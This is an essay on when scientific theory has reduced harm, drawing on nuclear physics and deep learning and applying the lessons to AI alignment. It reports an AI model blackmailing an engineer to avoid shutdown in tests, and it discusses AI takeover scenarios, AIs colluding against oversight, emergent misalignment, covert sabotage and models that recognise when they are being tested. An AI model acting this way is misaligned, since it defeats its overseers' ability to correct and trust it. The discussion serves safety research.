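These studies mostly count departures from what a program's designers meant it to do. Michael Jackson, a veteran of software design, argues that this misses most of the trouble. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, disputes an idea of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted the specification to act as a "firewall". On one side, people would decide what they wanted by experiment. On the other, programmers would prove that they had built it. Jackson replies that software for a physical machine cannot be separated from the world so neatly. (He is less reliable on steam, since he credits thermodynamics with eliminating boiler explosions.)

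Jackson's main example is radiotherapy. Between 1985 and 1987, software defects in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation. Jackson writes that to judge such a system, we have to ask whether the right patients receive the right dose in the right place. That depends on how the equipment behaves, how staff position the patient and what they do when something looks wrong. A specification of the program alone would leave out much of this, so a proof that the program meets its specification would not cover it either.

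## Can theory make the first attempt safe?

The Gripen's engineers changed its control laws after a crash, and cryptographers worked out how to repair OCB2 after an attack. Some alignment researchers think people won't get a second chance like this with a very capable AI, because they may be unable to correct it after its first serious failure. This possibility makes theory especially important in alignment, because if people cannot safely run experiments in the conditions that matter, they have to use safer experiments to predict what will happen there, and a good theory would let them do so.

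### The first-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, people may build an AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. If it does try, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.
3. Until then, everything people know about controlling AI comes from weaker systems, whose failures they survived.
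4. The methods they developed on weaker systems must therefore work on the stronger one the first time.

The authors add that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, in a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, but a test in a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. An AI may also recognise that conditions have changed and behave differently, so good behaviour when little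 is at stake does not show whether we can trust it when the stakes are much higher.

Yudkowsky does not expect theory to make the first attempt safe. He writes that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle, and he thinks nobody wise would try to build a superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. His argument is strongest against statistical guarantees, which assume that a system will be used in conditions like those it was tested in. Theorems in robust control cover untested machines, but only if someone knows how far the real machine may differ from the mathematical model.

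The main reply is that people can learn enough from weaker systems. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith points out that researchers might catch an AI attempting a takeover that fails, and learn from it. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. In earlier replies to Yudkowsky, quoted in comments on *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano expected trial and error to reveal a lot about alignment, and Sam Marks suggested that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation of AI could align a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

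Small steps do not remove the difficulty, because at some step failure is no longer survivable. But they may make each step easier to predict from the last. Both sides agree that experiments on weaker systems teach people something, but they disagree about whether it will be enough. Nuclear physicists faced a similar question in the 1940s and 1950s, when they had to calculate what would happen in conditions that nobody had yet produced.

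### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and the physicists who designed the first atomic bomb wondered whether it could make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release enough energy to heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. They had ruled this out before the first test in July 1945, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report, which IFPAN, a Polish physics institute, dates to April 1946.

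The fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. For each nitrogen nucleus,

energy gained per second = ½NσvQ

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, σ is the target area each presents to the others, v is their average relative speed, and Q is the energy one reaction releases. Nobody had measured σ, so the three physicists assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, which gave a target area of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of it stayed where it was produced. At a temperature of about 100 billion degrees, which physicists write as 10 MeV, these assumptions give a gain of about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

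The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was lowest just above 10 MeV, at about 1.6. At that temperature, a nucleus gaining 1.3 MeV per microsecond would lose about 2.1 MeV, so the air would cool.

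No bomb of the time could have come close to that temperature over a large enough region. The physicists considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of uranium. Radiation escaping a region that large would also take extra energy from the electrons. The physicists checked whether steam from the oceans could help the reaction by adding hydrogen, and found that it could not add much.

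Even so, they concluded only that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They could not exclude a more complicated form of burning, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The physicist Hans Bethe was less guarded. In a 1991 interview, quoted on Physics Forums by undefined314, he said Konopinski had shown that ignition was "incredibly impossible".

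### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons), but it reached 15 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, a still heavier form, which the bomb makes from lithium as it explodes:

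lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium

Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes. The rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron, and RallyPoint's *5 Nuclear Test Failures Caught on Tape* reports that the designers did not count it as reactive. But a fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 apart:

lithium-7 + neutron → helium + tritium + neutron

This also produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The designers had therefore not accounted for the fuel that more than half of their lithium would produce.

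Radioactive fallout from the test reached inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. *The Bravo Accident* reports that fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing vessel. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, think the missing reaction was mostly not to blame for this harm. They worked for Los Alamos and a US defence agency, so they were not neutral, but they support their account with messages from the time.

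Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent the task force an upper limit for the size of the explosion. They did not expect it to be that large, but said that safety planning should allow for it. The actual explosion, at 15 megatons, was within this limit. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had privately assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft should stay. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

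The islanders had no such protection. According to *The Bravo Accident*, forecasters thought debris would take at least 12 hours to reach the nearest inhabited atolls and would be safe by then. But the winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, an ordinary error, and the bomb stood on a coral reef, which added heavy particles that fell quickly. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the atolls even if the yield had been as predicted, because a 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud of similar height and width, though they accept that the extra yield made matters worse. If they are right, a correct calculation of the lithium reactions would not have kept the islanders safe, because the planners had also left too little margin for error in the fallout forecast.

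### Why did the Hanford reactor stop?

In September 1944, the chemical company DuPont started the first large reactor for making plutonium, which it had built at Hanford, in Washington State. The reactor's design power was 250,000 kilowatts, compared with an initial 1,000 for the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, according to the Department of Energy's *B Reactor*.

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each fission cause further fissions. The chain dies out if the average number of new fissions per fission stays below one. The designers at Hanford could get this number only about 2 per cent above one, and some of that margin had to make up for neutrons lost to the cooling water and other materials.

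Soon after it started, the reactor began to lose power and then shut down. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays within hours into xenon-135, a very strong neutron absorber. As xenon built up, it absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction stopped. The xenon then decayed and the reactor could start again, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains.

The strength of this effect depends on the *flux*, φ, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. Once the xenon has reached a steady level,

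share of xenon that absorbs a neutron before decaying = σφ / (σφ + λ)

where σ is the target area of a xenon nucleus and λ is its rate of decay. With σ at 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ square centimetres and λ at 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per second, a flux of 5 trillion, roughly right for Hanford at full power, gives a share of 45 per cent. About six xenon nuclei form for every 100 fissions, so xenon takes nearly three of the 240 or so neutrons that those fissions release. That is just over 1 per cent, or more than half of what the designers had to spare. In a reactor with a fiftieth of the flux, the share is under 2 per cent and the loss is easy to miss.

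The physicist John Wheeler had looked for an effect like this. He had calculated that the reactor would work as long as no fission product had a target area above about 150,000 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The largest then known was about 50,000 barns, but xenon-135's turned out to be 3.5 million. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalls going to Oak Ridge with Wheeler to look for signs of such a product, but the operators there had not calibrated their instruments well enough to detect one. Babcock could have insisted on better measurements, but he did not want to make enemies of people he had to work with.

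Extra fuel rescued the reactor. The original design had 1,500 tubes for uranium, and DuPont's engineers raised this to 2,004. Babcock told the manufacturing managers that they needed a reserve because small changes, such as thicker aluminium and holes for instruments, kept using up neutrons. The change took about a week, and it had to happen before the shielding blocks left the factory. Some scientists complained that DuPont was being too cautious. George Graves, the engineer who pushed hardest for the tubes, became the hero of a poem by his colleagues, quoted in *The Control Room*, in which he warns that "the longhairs may have missed". (The longhairs were the scientists.)

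With fuel in the extra tubes, the reactor could overcome the xenon. Babcock estimated that without the extra tubes it would at first have made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of the planned 250. Wheeler quickly identified xenon as the cause of the shutdown because he had already thought about fission products and could compare the reactor's recovery with their known decay rates.

### When was calculation enough?

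Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not need to know how often nitrogen nuclei react. They could assume a rate that was almost certainly too high and still show that the air would cool. The same method would have failed at Hanford, because xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons as if its nucleus had more than a million times its actual area. This is possible because slow neutrons behave like waves much wider than a nucleus. An upper limit is useful only if there is good reason to think nothing can exceed it. Wheeler's limit was three times the largest value anyone had measured, which was not a good enough reason to trust it.

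It was also partly luck that the mechanism missing from the theory at Hanford stopped the reactor, whereas the one at Bikini made the explosion larger. People at both sites had allowed for unknown errors, and the allowance for Bravo's yield probably protected the aircrews. But such allowances can be too small or cover the wrong quantity, as happened with the islanders.

We should be careful about counting the ignition calculation as a success for theory, because nobody would have survived to record a failure. Eight years later, Bravo's designers at the same laboratory missed an important reaction, which is a reason to doubt that physicists could reliably list every mechanism. The ignition argument is still stronger than the Bravo prediction, because its assumptions exaggerated the danger at almost every step.

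Hanford supports both sides of the argument about AI. The weaker reactor at Oak Ridge contained the relevant evidence, as Carlsmith's reply would suggest, but people who suspected a problem went there and failed to find it. Better instruments would have helped, because a xenon nucleus behaves the same way in a small reactor as in a large one, and Wheeler could have used the formula to calculate how the effect grows with the flux. Alignment researchers do not yet know which properties of a weak AI will stay the same in a stronger one, and an AI's willingness to cooperate may change because it has become strong enough to refuse.

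Establishing an upper limit on what an AI can do may be easier than predicting what it will choose to do. Carlsmith recommends trying to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, by keeping power widely distributed and strengthening defences. He thinks this will be harder for groups of AIs, because people may need some AIs to restrain others, and those AIs might cooperate with each other instead.

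## Can theory predict how AI models learn and behave?

AI developers have a few rules that, like the xenon formula, let them predict what a large system will do from measurements of a small one, and they use these rules to plan expensive training runs. Most of the rules concern how well a model learns, but for safety, people also need to know how it will behave.

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers start with random weights, run examples through the network and calculate the *loss*, a single number for how wrong its outputs are. They then work out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and move every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

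new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is the step size, also called the learning rate, and the slope is the change in loss per unit change in that weight. A computer repeats this update many thousands of times. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want.

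### What classical learning theory promised

A network can label its training photographs correctly because it has learned what cats look like, or because it has memorised which photographs have the label "cat". Only the former helps with new photographs. Learning theorists therefore looked for a guarantee on the gap between a model's error on new examples and its error on the training examples. One of the simplest is

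gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where n is the number of training examples, M is the number of different rules the model could learn, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. It assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. A model with ten weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2³²⁰ rules. With 50,000 examples and a δ of 5 per cent, its gap is at most 4.7 percentage points.

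For a network with 1,649,402 weights, the same formula gives a limit of about 1,900 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this limit is uninformative. Theorists had subtler measures of a model's flexibility than counting its rules. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a model can fit labels assigned by coin toss. Perhaps large networks were much less flexible than their size suggested.

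In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing its labels with random ones.

| Network | Weights | Correct on new images, true labels | Correct on training images, random labels | Correct on new images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
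| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With random labels there is no pattern to learn, so the networks did no better than guessing on new images. Yet the networks memorised the training labels almost perfectly, with the same settings and only slightly more training time.

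The gap between the Inception network's training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, though the network, images and training method were the same. Any guarantee that depends only on those three things must allow for a gap of 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 with true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the classical account still fails if we assume the network could effectively represent only simple rules. Such a network could not have fit the random labels, as this one did.

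Zhang and colleagues also tested another standard explanation, regularisation. Regularisation techniques discourage memorising, for instance by keeping the weights small. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the two they were using, the Inception network's accuracy on new images fell only from 89 to 86 per cent.

The classical theorems were correct, like the loose security proofs that Koblitz and Menezes criticised, but they guaranteed too little to be useful for networks of this size. The experiment does not rule out guarantees that take account of the labels. Zhang and colleagues suspected that gradient descent itself favours simple solutions and showed this for linear models, but this preference did not explain why some network designs do better than others.

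### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think that a theory of deep learning should mostly predict what typically happens, and worry less about guarantees for the worst case. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and *learning mechanics* would treat a network's weights in a similar way. Researchers also have an advantage over most scientists, because they know the exact rule by which the weights change and can record every one of them. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect each other. Simon and colleagues give five reasons to think that a theory is possible anyway:

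1. Theorists can solve the equations of training exactly for some simplified networks.
2. Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
3. Some overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple empirical laws.
4. Theorists can work out how some training settings should change with the size of a network, so developers need less trial and error.
5. Different networks often learn similar things. Two designs of image generator, for example, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point. (How similar two networks look inside depends heavily on how researchers compare them.)

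The simplest solvable network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose the right answer is s times the input and the two weights start equal. If u is their product, training changes it at the rate

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

Starting from u = 0.01, the network takes 0.75 units of time to get halfway to a strong pattern (s = 4) and 2.3 units to get halfway to a weak one (s = 1). Larger networks of this kind can learn many patterns at once, and they learn the strong ones first. Realistic networks also tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, although nobody can solve their equations.

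Sceptics object that researchers have sought such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has only recently produced so many regularities to explain, and that experiments are now quick and cheap. Others object that large language models are too complicated, and the reply is that a theory of one part can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Both replies are reasonable, and a useful partial theory of the step size already exists.

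Simon and colleagues have a less secure answer to the suggestion that AI will understand itself before people do. They expected human scientists working with AI to make the breakthroughs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, have since had AI agents search for ways to correct ten known faults in models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. The agents worked by trial and error rather than from theory, but their results make continued human leadership look less certain. Simon and colleagues also argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand, which remains true whether humans or AI discover it.

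### Scaling laws

The most widely used regularity in deep learning is that loss falls predictably as models grow. Within a family of similar models, and as long as data and computing power do not run short, the simplest version is

loss = A / Nᵃ

where N is the number of parameters, and A and a are constants that researchers find by measurement. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and of computing. To take made-up figures, suppose a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 4.0 and one with 100 million has a loss of 3.2. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.8, so a model with a billion parameters should have a loss of about 2.6, and the developer can decide whether that is worth paying for.

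This is a real prediction, but a scaling law is still empirical. Theorists have proposed several explanations, most of them based on patterns in the data. According to Simon and colleagues, none can reliably predict the exponent a for realistic models before someone measures it. Without a derivation, developers cannot calculate where the law will stop holding, just as the carpenter could not with the shelves, although developers have far better measurements.

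### The edge of stability

If the step size is too large, training can become unstable, much as Maxwell's governors did when they reacted too strongly. Consider a loss with a single weight x and a curvature of a:

loss = ½ax²

The slope is ax, so each step multiplies x by (1 − ηa). If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and x swings back and forth across zero, landing farther away each time. With a step size η of 0.01, the limit is 200. Over 20 steps, the swings shrink to about an eighth of their original size when the curvature a is 190, and grow nearly sevenfold when it is 210.

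A real network has many weights, and its *sharpness* is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most steeply. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during training. In one run with a step size of 0.01, it rose to 200. The weights then began to swing by increasing amounts, as the formula predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Optimisation theory did not predict what would happen next. The loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed close to 200. In another experiment they cut the step size partway through training, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness started climbing at once and stopped only at the new limit. This is strong evidence that the step size determines the level at which the sharpness settles.

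Theorists derived the limit of 2/η long before these experiments, but they explained only afterwards why training survives there. We can see the main idea by letting the curvature depend on a second weight, y:

loss = ½a(y)x²

The slope in the y direction is ½x² times the rate at which a changes with y. Training moves y down that slope, towards smaller values of a, and moves it faster when the swings in x are larger. So the swings drive the network towards places where the loss is less sharply curved, and then they die down. Zhu, Wang and colleagues proved for one simple function that training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η (*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, 2022). Simon and colleagues describe later work that closely predicts the path of the weights in realistic networks.

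Researchers have observed that sharpness rises, but they still mostly cannot explain why. Theorists have proved that it rises in simplified linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. The whole pattern also applies to a training method that developers almost never use, in which every step uses all the training data. In practice, they use a small random batch for each step, and then the sharpness does not settle at any particular value.

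### Tuning a small model to set a large one

Developers usually find a good step size by trying several, which is too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings, but under the usual rules the best settings change with size. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, show why with a tiny network that has n units in its middle layer:

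output = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) × input

The weights u start with an average square of 1. One step of training adds θ times each u to the matching v, where θ depends on the step size and the error. For a given input, this changes the output in proportion to

θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θn

At the same step size, a network 8,192 units wide therefore changes 32 times as much as one 256 units wide. Dividing the step size for v by n keeps the change at about θ for any width. *Maximal update parametrization*, or μP, is a set of rules like this for every part of a network.

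Yang and colleagues trained image networks of both widths. The best step size differed by a factor of about ten under the usual rules but was the same under μP. They then tuned a language model with 13 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 350 million, the size of the well-known model BERT-large. The larger model beat BERT-large's published scores, and all the tuning together took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. In a larger test, they copied settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the training.

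The rules for width come from a mathematical analysis of infinitely wide networks. Yang and colleagues also copied settings to deeper models, longer training runs and larger batches, but supported this only with experiments. The method does not work for the settings that control regularisation. Simon and colleagues add that a theory of infinite width cannot fully explain why copying works so well between networks of ordinary width.

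Of the three examples, μP most resembles Theodorsen's work on flutter, because people derived a rule, applied it to a design and got the result they wanted, in this case cheaper training. Like Carnot's theory, μP is about efficiency, and a developer can use it to train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one.

### Why a low loss does not mean good conduct

Loss is an average, and the behaviour that matters most for safety may be rare. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work once in a million answers, and its loss on that answer is ten times the usual. Its average loss rises by less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. A scaling law could predict this model's loss almost perfectly without revealing the sabotage. Average-case theory has the same limitation, although it works well for the quantities that Simon and colleagues want to predict. They accept that their approach is a long way from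 what they call model psychology, the study of a model's personality and goals, but hope that mechanistic interpretability will connect the two.

So far, researchers have learned how models behave mainly from unexpected results. In 2025 they found that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code could become hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect they call *emergent misalignment*. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes one test in which the model's answers included a wish to "enslave humanity". No theory of training had led researchers to expect that such narrow fine-tuning would change a model's apparent values.

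Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that the outcome also depends on what a model was trained on before fine-tuning. They trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. The reasoning is the same as with the random labels. If identical fine-tuning can produce different conduct, nobody can predict the conduct from the fine-tuning data alone.

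### Teaching a model to behave

Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem when they tried to correct their model Claude Sonnet 4. They had tested it in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. It did so 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three such tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the researchers fine-tuned the model in different ways.

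They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the tests, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set lowered it to about 1 per cent. Then they tried conversations in which a human user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice. These looked much less like the tests, yet 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. The advice data worked much better because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

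Kutasov and colleagues called several of these results surprising, but they think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They therefore expected that documents about the constitution, and stories about admirable AIs, would improve its behaviour. In their experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They had correctly predicted the direction of the change, but their explanation gave no way to calculate its size beforehand.

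### Is the gap closing?

The gap seems to be closing a little on the experimental side. Chen and colleagues' AI agents found corrections that still worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten faults in the study already had public tests, which the agents could use to measure progress. The agents would have no such measure for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

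According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and finding out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey presents the change as a response to urgent problems, including real cyberattacks by AI systems, and not as an admission that the earlier goal was impossible. The team still wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's conduct. But Simon and colleagues were counting on interpretability research to connect their physics to a model's behaviour, and one of the leading groups in that field has moved much of its effort to diagnosis.

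Conduct is also harder to measure than loss. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples similar to its blackmail tests. The model's blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, uses the same model to illustrate a problem that Yudkowsky raised and that Theodorsen did not face with wings: the model could recognise when it was being tested.

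Some theorists are trying to predict more than a model's average performance. *piramid progress and plans*, a research update on the forum LessWrong, describes a theory that predicts which questions a model will get right or wrong together. If this worked for a large language model, developers could use a failure on one test to anticipate failures in situations they had not tried. So far the theory works for random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the final layer and the earlier layers keep their random starting weights. The next target is networks that learn their own features. Any theory of how models behave will have to cover these networks, because a model that starts with random weights has to learn any values it ends up with.

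## Which conditions separate the useful theories from the useless ones?

Researchers do not yet have a theory of how an AI model will behave, so anyone who wants to support work on one has to choose among the attempts before seeing the results. History can help with that choice if the theories that reduced harm shared a feature that people could have noticed at the time. The table applies the four questions about the bookshelf to the main historical cases.

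| Theory | Danger | What people derived | How they tested it | Did harm fall because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of heat | Bursting boilers | A limit on efficiency | Not on bursting | No sign of it |
| Stress formula, Fairbairn's law for tubes | Bursting or collapsing boilers | Plate thickness, spacing of rings | Pressure tests | Partly, through inspection |
| Rayleigh's wing theory | Too little lift | Lift, about four times too low | Wind tunnels | No |
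| Circulation theory | Too little lift, weak wings | Lift, drag and loads | Wind tunnels | It mostly improved performance |
| Flutter theory | Wings shaking apart | A critical speed and ways to raise it | Wind tunnels, test flights | Probably, but accident rates are missing |
| Malaria models | Infection | Why killing adult mosquitoes works, how long to spray | Field trials | Unclear, since DDT worked before the formula |
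| Rashevsky's cells | None | An explanation of cell division | Hardly at all | No |
| Nerve equations | None at first | Speed of an impulse | Measurements on the same fibre | Perhaps later, in drug safety |
| Catastrophe theory | Riots and wars | An explanation of sudden change | Records from one prison | No |
| General equilibrium | None in particular | Proof that balancing prices exist | Few testable predictions | No |
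| Matching theory | Patients without a kidney donor | Rules for exchanging donors | Real exchanges | Yes |
| Deflection theory | Traffic bending a bridge | Depth of deck needed | Traffic, but not wind | It contributed to the Tacoma collapse |
| Gaussian copula | Loans defaulting together | Chance of joint default | Little data on mortgages | It probably contributed to losses |
| Security definitions | Broken codes | Codes that resist stated attacks | Public attacks | Probably, where people used them |
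| Program proofs | Software bugs | Code that meets its specification | Random tests, hired attackers | Very few bugs in the proved parts |
| Ignition calculation | Burning air | An upper limit on heating | No safe test exists | Nobody can tell |
| Wheeler's reactor limit | A stalled reactor | Largest neutron loss to expect, too low | The reactor itself | No, spare fuel tubes rescued it |

Seven features might explain why some of these theories helped:

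1. The theory describes the failure itself.
2. People can measure its quantities.
3. Tests are cheap and could prove it wrong.
4. It gives designers something they can set.
5. Theorists work beside experimenters.
6. People keep their safety margins until someone has tested the theory at the new scale.
7. An institution turns the results into rules.

A single theory that helped without one of these features is enough to show that the feature is not necessary.

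### Is the failure in the equations?

No theory in the table reduced a danger that its equations left out. Carnot's theory left out the strength of the boiler, and deflection theory left out the twisting of the deck. The nerve equations described a squid's nerve, and their descendants became useful for checking drugs for dangerous effects on the heart only after Noble and others had written new equations for the heart.

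This condition therefore looks necessary, although it is partly circular, because a theory that ignores a danger can't be used to calculate a number for it. The condition is still useful because people can check it in advance. An engineer in 1938 could have asked which term in Moisseiff's equations represented the wind. But the condition is not sufficient, since Zeeman's model of riots and the copula model of loans that default together both met it without being useful.

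### Can people measure what goes into it?

Zeeman's model lacked a good measure of the tension in a prison, and the copula lacked a good estimate of the correlation between mortgage securities.

A theory can be useful without measurements, however. The ignition calculation used a deliberately high reaction rate instead of a measured one, and cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions that anyone can try to break. Such substitutes are only as reliable as the reasons for believing them, and Wheeler's reasons for his limit at Hanford were too weak.

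Ross didn't need a value for the mosquito threshold, because it was useful just to know that the threshold existed. A theory that only tells people whether to increase or reduce something can be useful before anyone has measured much, but one that sets a safe load or rating needs either a measured value or a limit that people have good reason to trust.

### Which conditions only help?

Cheap tests helped a great deal, as with Theodorsen's small wings and the Utah group's random programs. But the Garki trial was slow and expensive and still showed why spraying fell short, and the ignition calculation had no test. Whether a test covers the danger in question matters more than its price. Deflection theory worked well for traffic on every bridge, but that success gave no information about wind.

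It also helped when theorists and experimenters worked together, as at Göttingen and Garki, or when the same people did both jobs, as Hodgkin and Huxley did. But Goldwasser and Micali developed their definition of security without a laboratory, so such collaboration is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because the banks' quants worked closely with traders and knew the copula's faults, but had good commercial reasons to keep using it.

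Theories were easy to apply when they gave designers a quantity they could set, such as the spacing of Fairbairn's rings. Others are useful because they show what is impossible, as Bode's integral does for controllers of unstable aircraft. A theory that gives a convenient result can also do harm, because people will use the result whether or not the theory is right. Moisseiff used deflection theory to justify an 8-foot girder for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and bankers relied on the copula to get AAA ratings.

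### Rules and margins

We can't tell from these cases whether a theory needs an institution to enforce its results. The 1852 Act seems to have made American steamboats safer, but the French law on boiler plates had no clear benefit. Institutions can also spread mistakes, as when an international standard included OCB2. Some way of spreading a result is useful, but law, insurance and professional habit have each worked in some cases and failed in others.

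Keeping a safety margin is a condition on the people who use a theory, and it has exceptions too. The George Washington Bridge stood with very little trussing, and the X-29 flew safely with less than the usual margin. Unlike Moisseiff, the X-29's designers knew exactly which margin they were giving up, because they needed an exemption. But a margin is the only item on the list that still protects people when a theory is wrong and nobody has noticed, as the spare tubes at Hanford did.

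### What should a theory leave out?

Every theory in the table contains simplifications, and some of the most useful contain large ones. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, considered which simplifications are acceptable. He imagined a complete model of plants and animals living together, with perhaps 100 equations and hundreds of quantities, some of which would take a lifetime each to measure. Nobody could solve the equations, and a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to us. (Computers have since made the solving easier, but not the measuring.)

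Levins concluded that modellers cannot have generality, realism and precision at once. Fishery biologists often gave up generality and made accurate predictions about one situation. Most physicists who entered the field gave up realism, hoping that their false assumptions would cancel out or do little damage. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only that one quantity would be greater than another.

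Several of the historical cases fit this scheme, but knowing which of the three qualities a theorist gave up is not enough to pick out the useful theories. Hodgkin and Huxley studied one kind of nerve fibre very precisely, Ross's threshold was general but had no number, and Rashevsky gave up realism. The circulation theory of the wing also gave up realism, since it left out the friction of the air, but it worked.

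A theory can safely leave out a detail if that detail could not change the answer to the question at hand. Early population geneticists knew that the strength of natural selection varies, but treated it as constant because they were asking whether weak selection could account for evolution at all. As Levins explains, an advantage that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 has effects between those of the two fixed values, so including the variation would not have changed their answer. Prandtl had a similar reason for ignoring friction except near the wing's surface. Rashevsky had much less reason to think that real cells would behave like his spheres.

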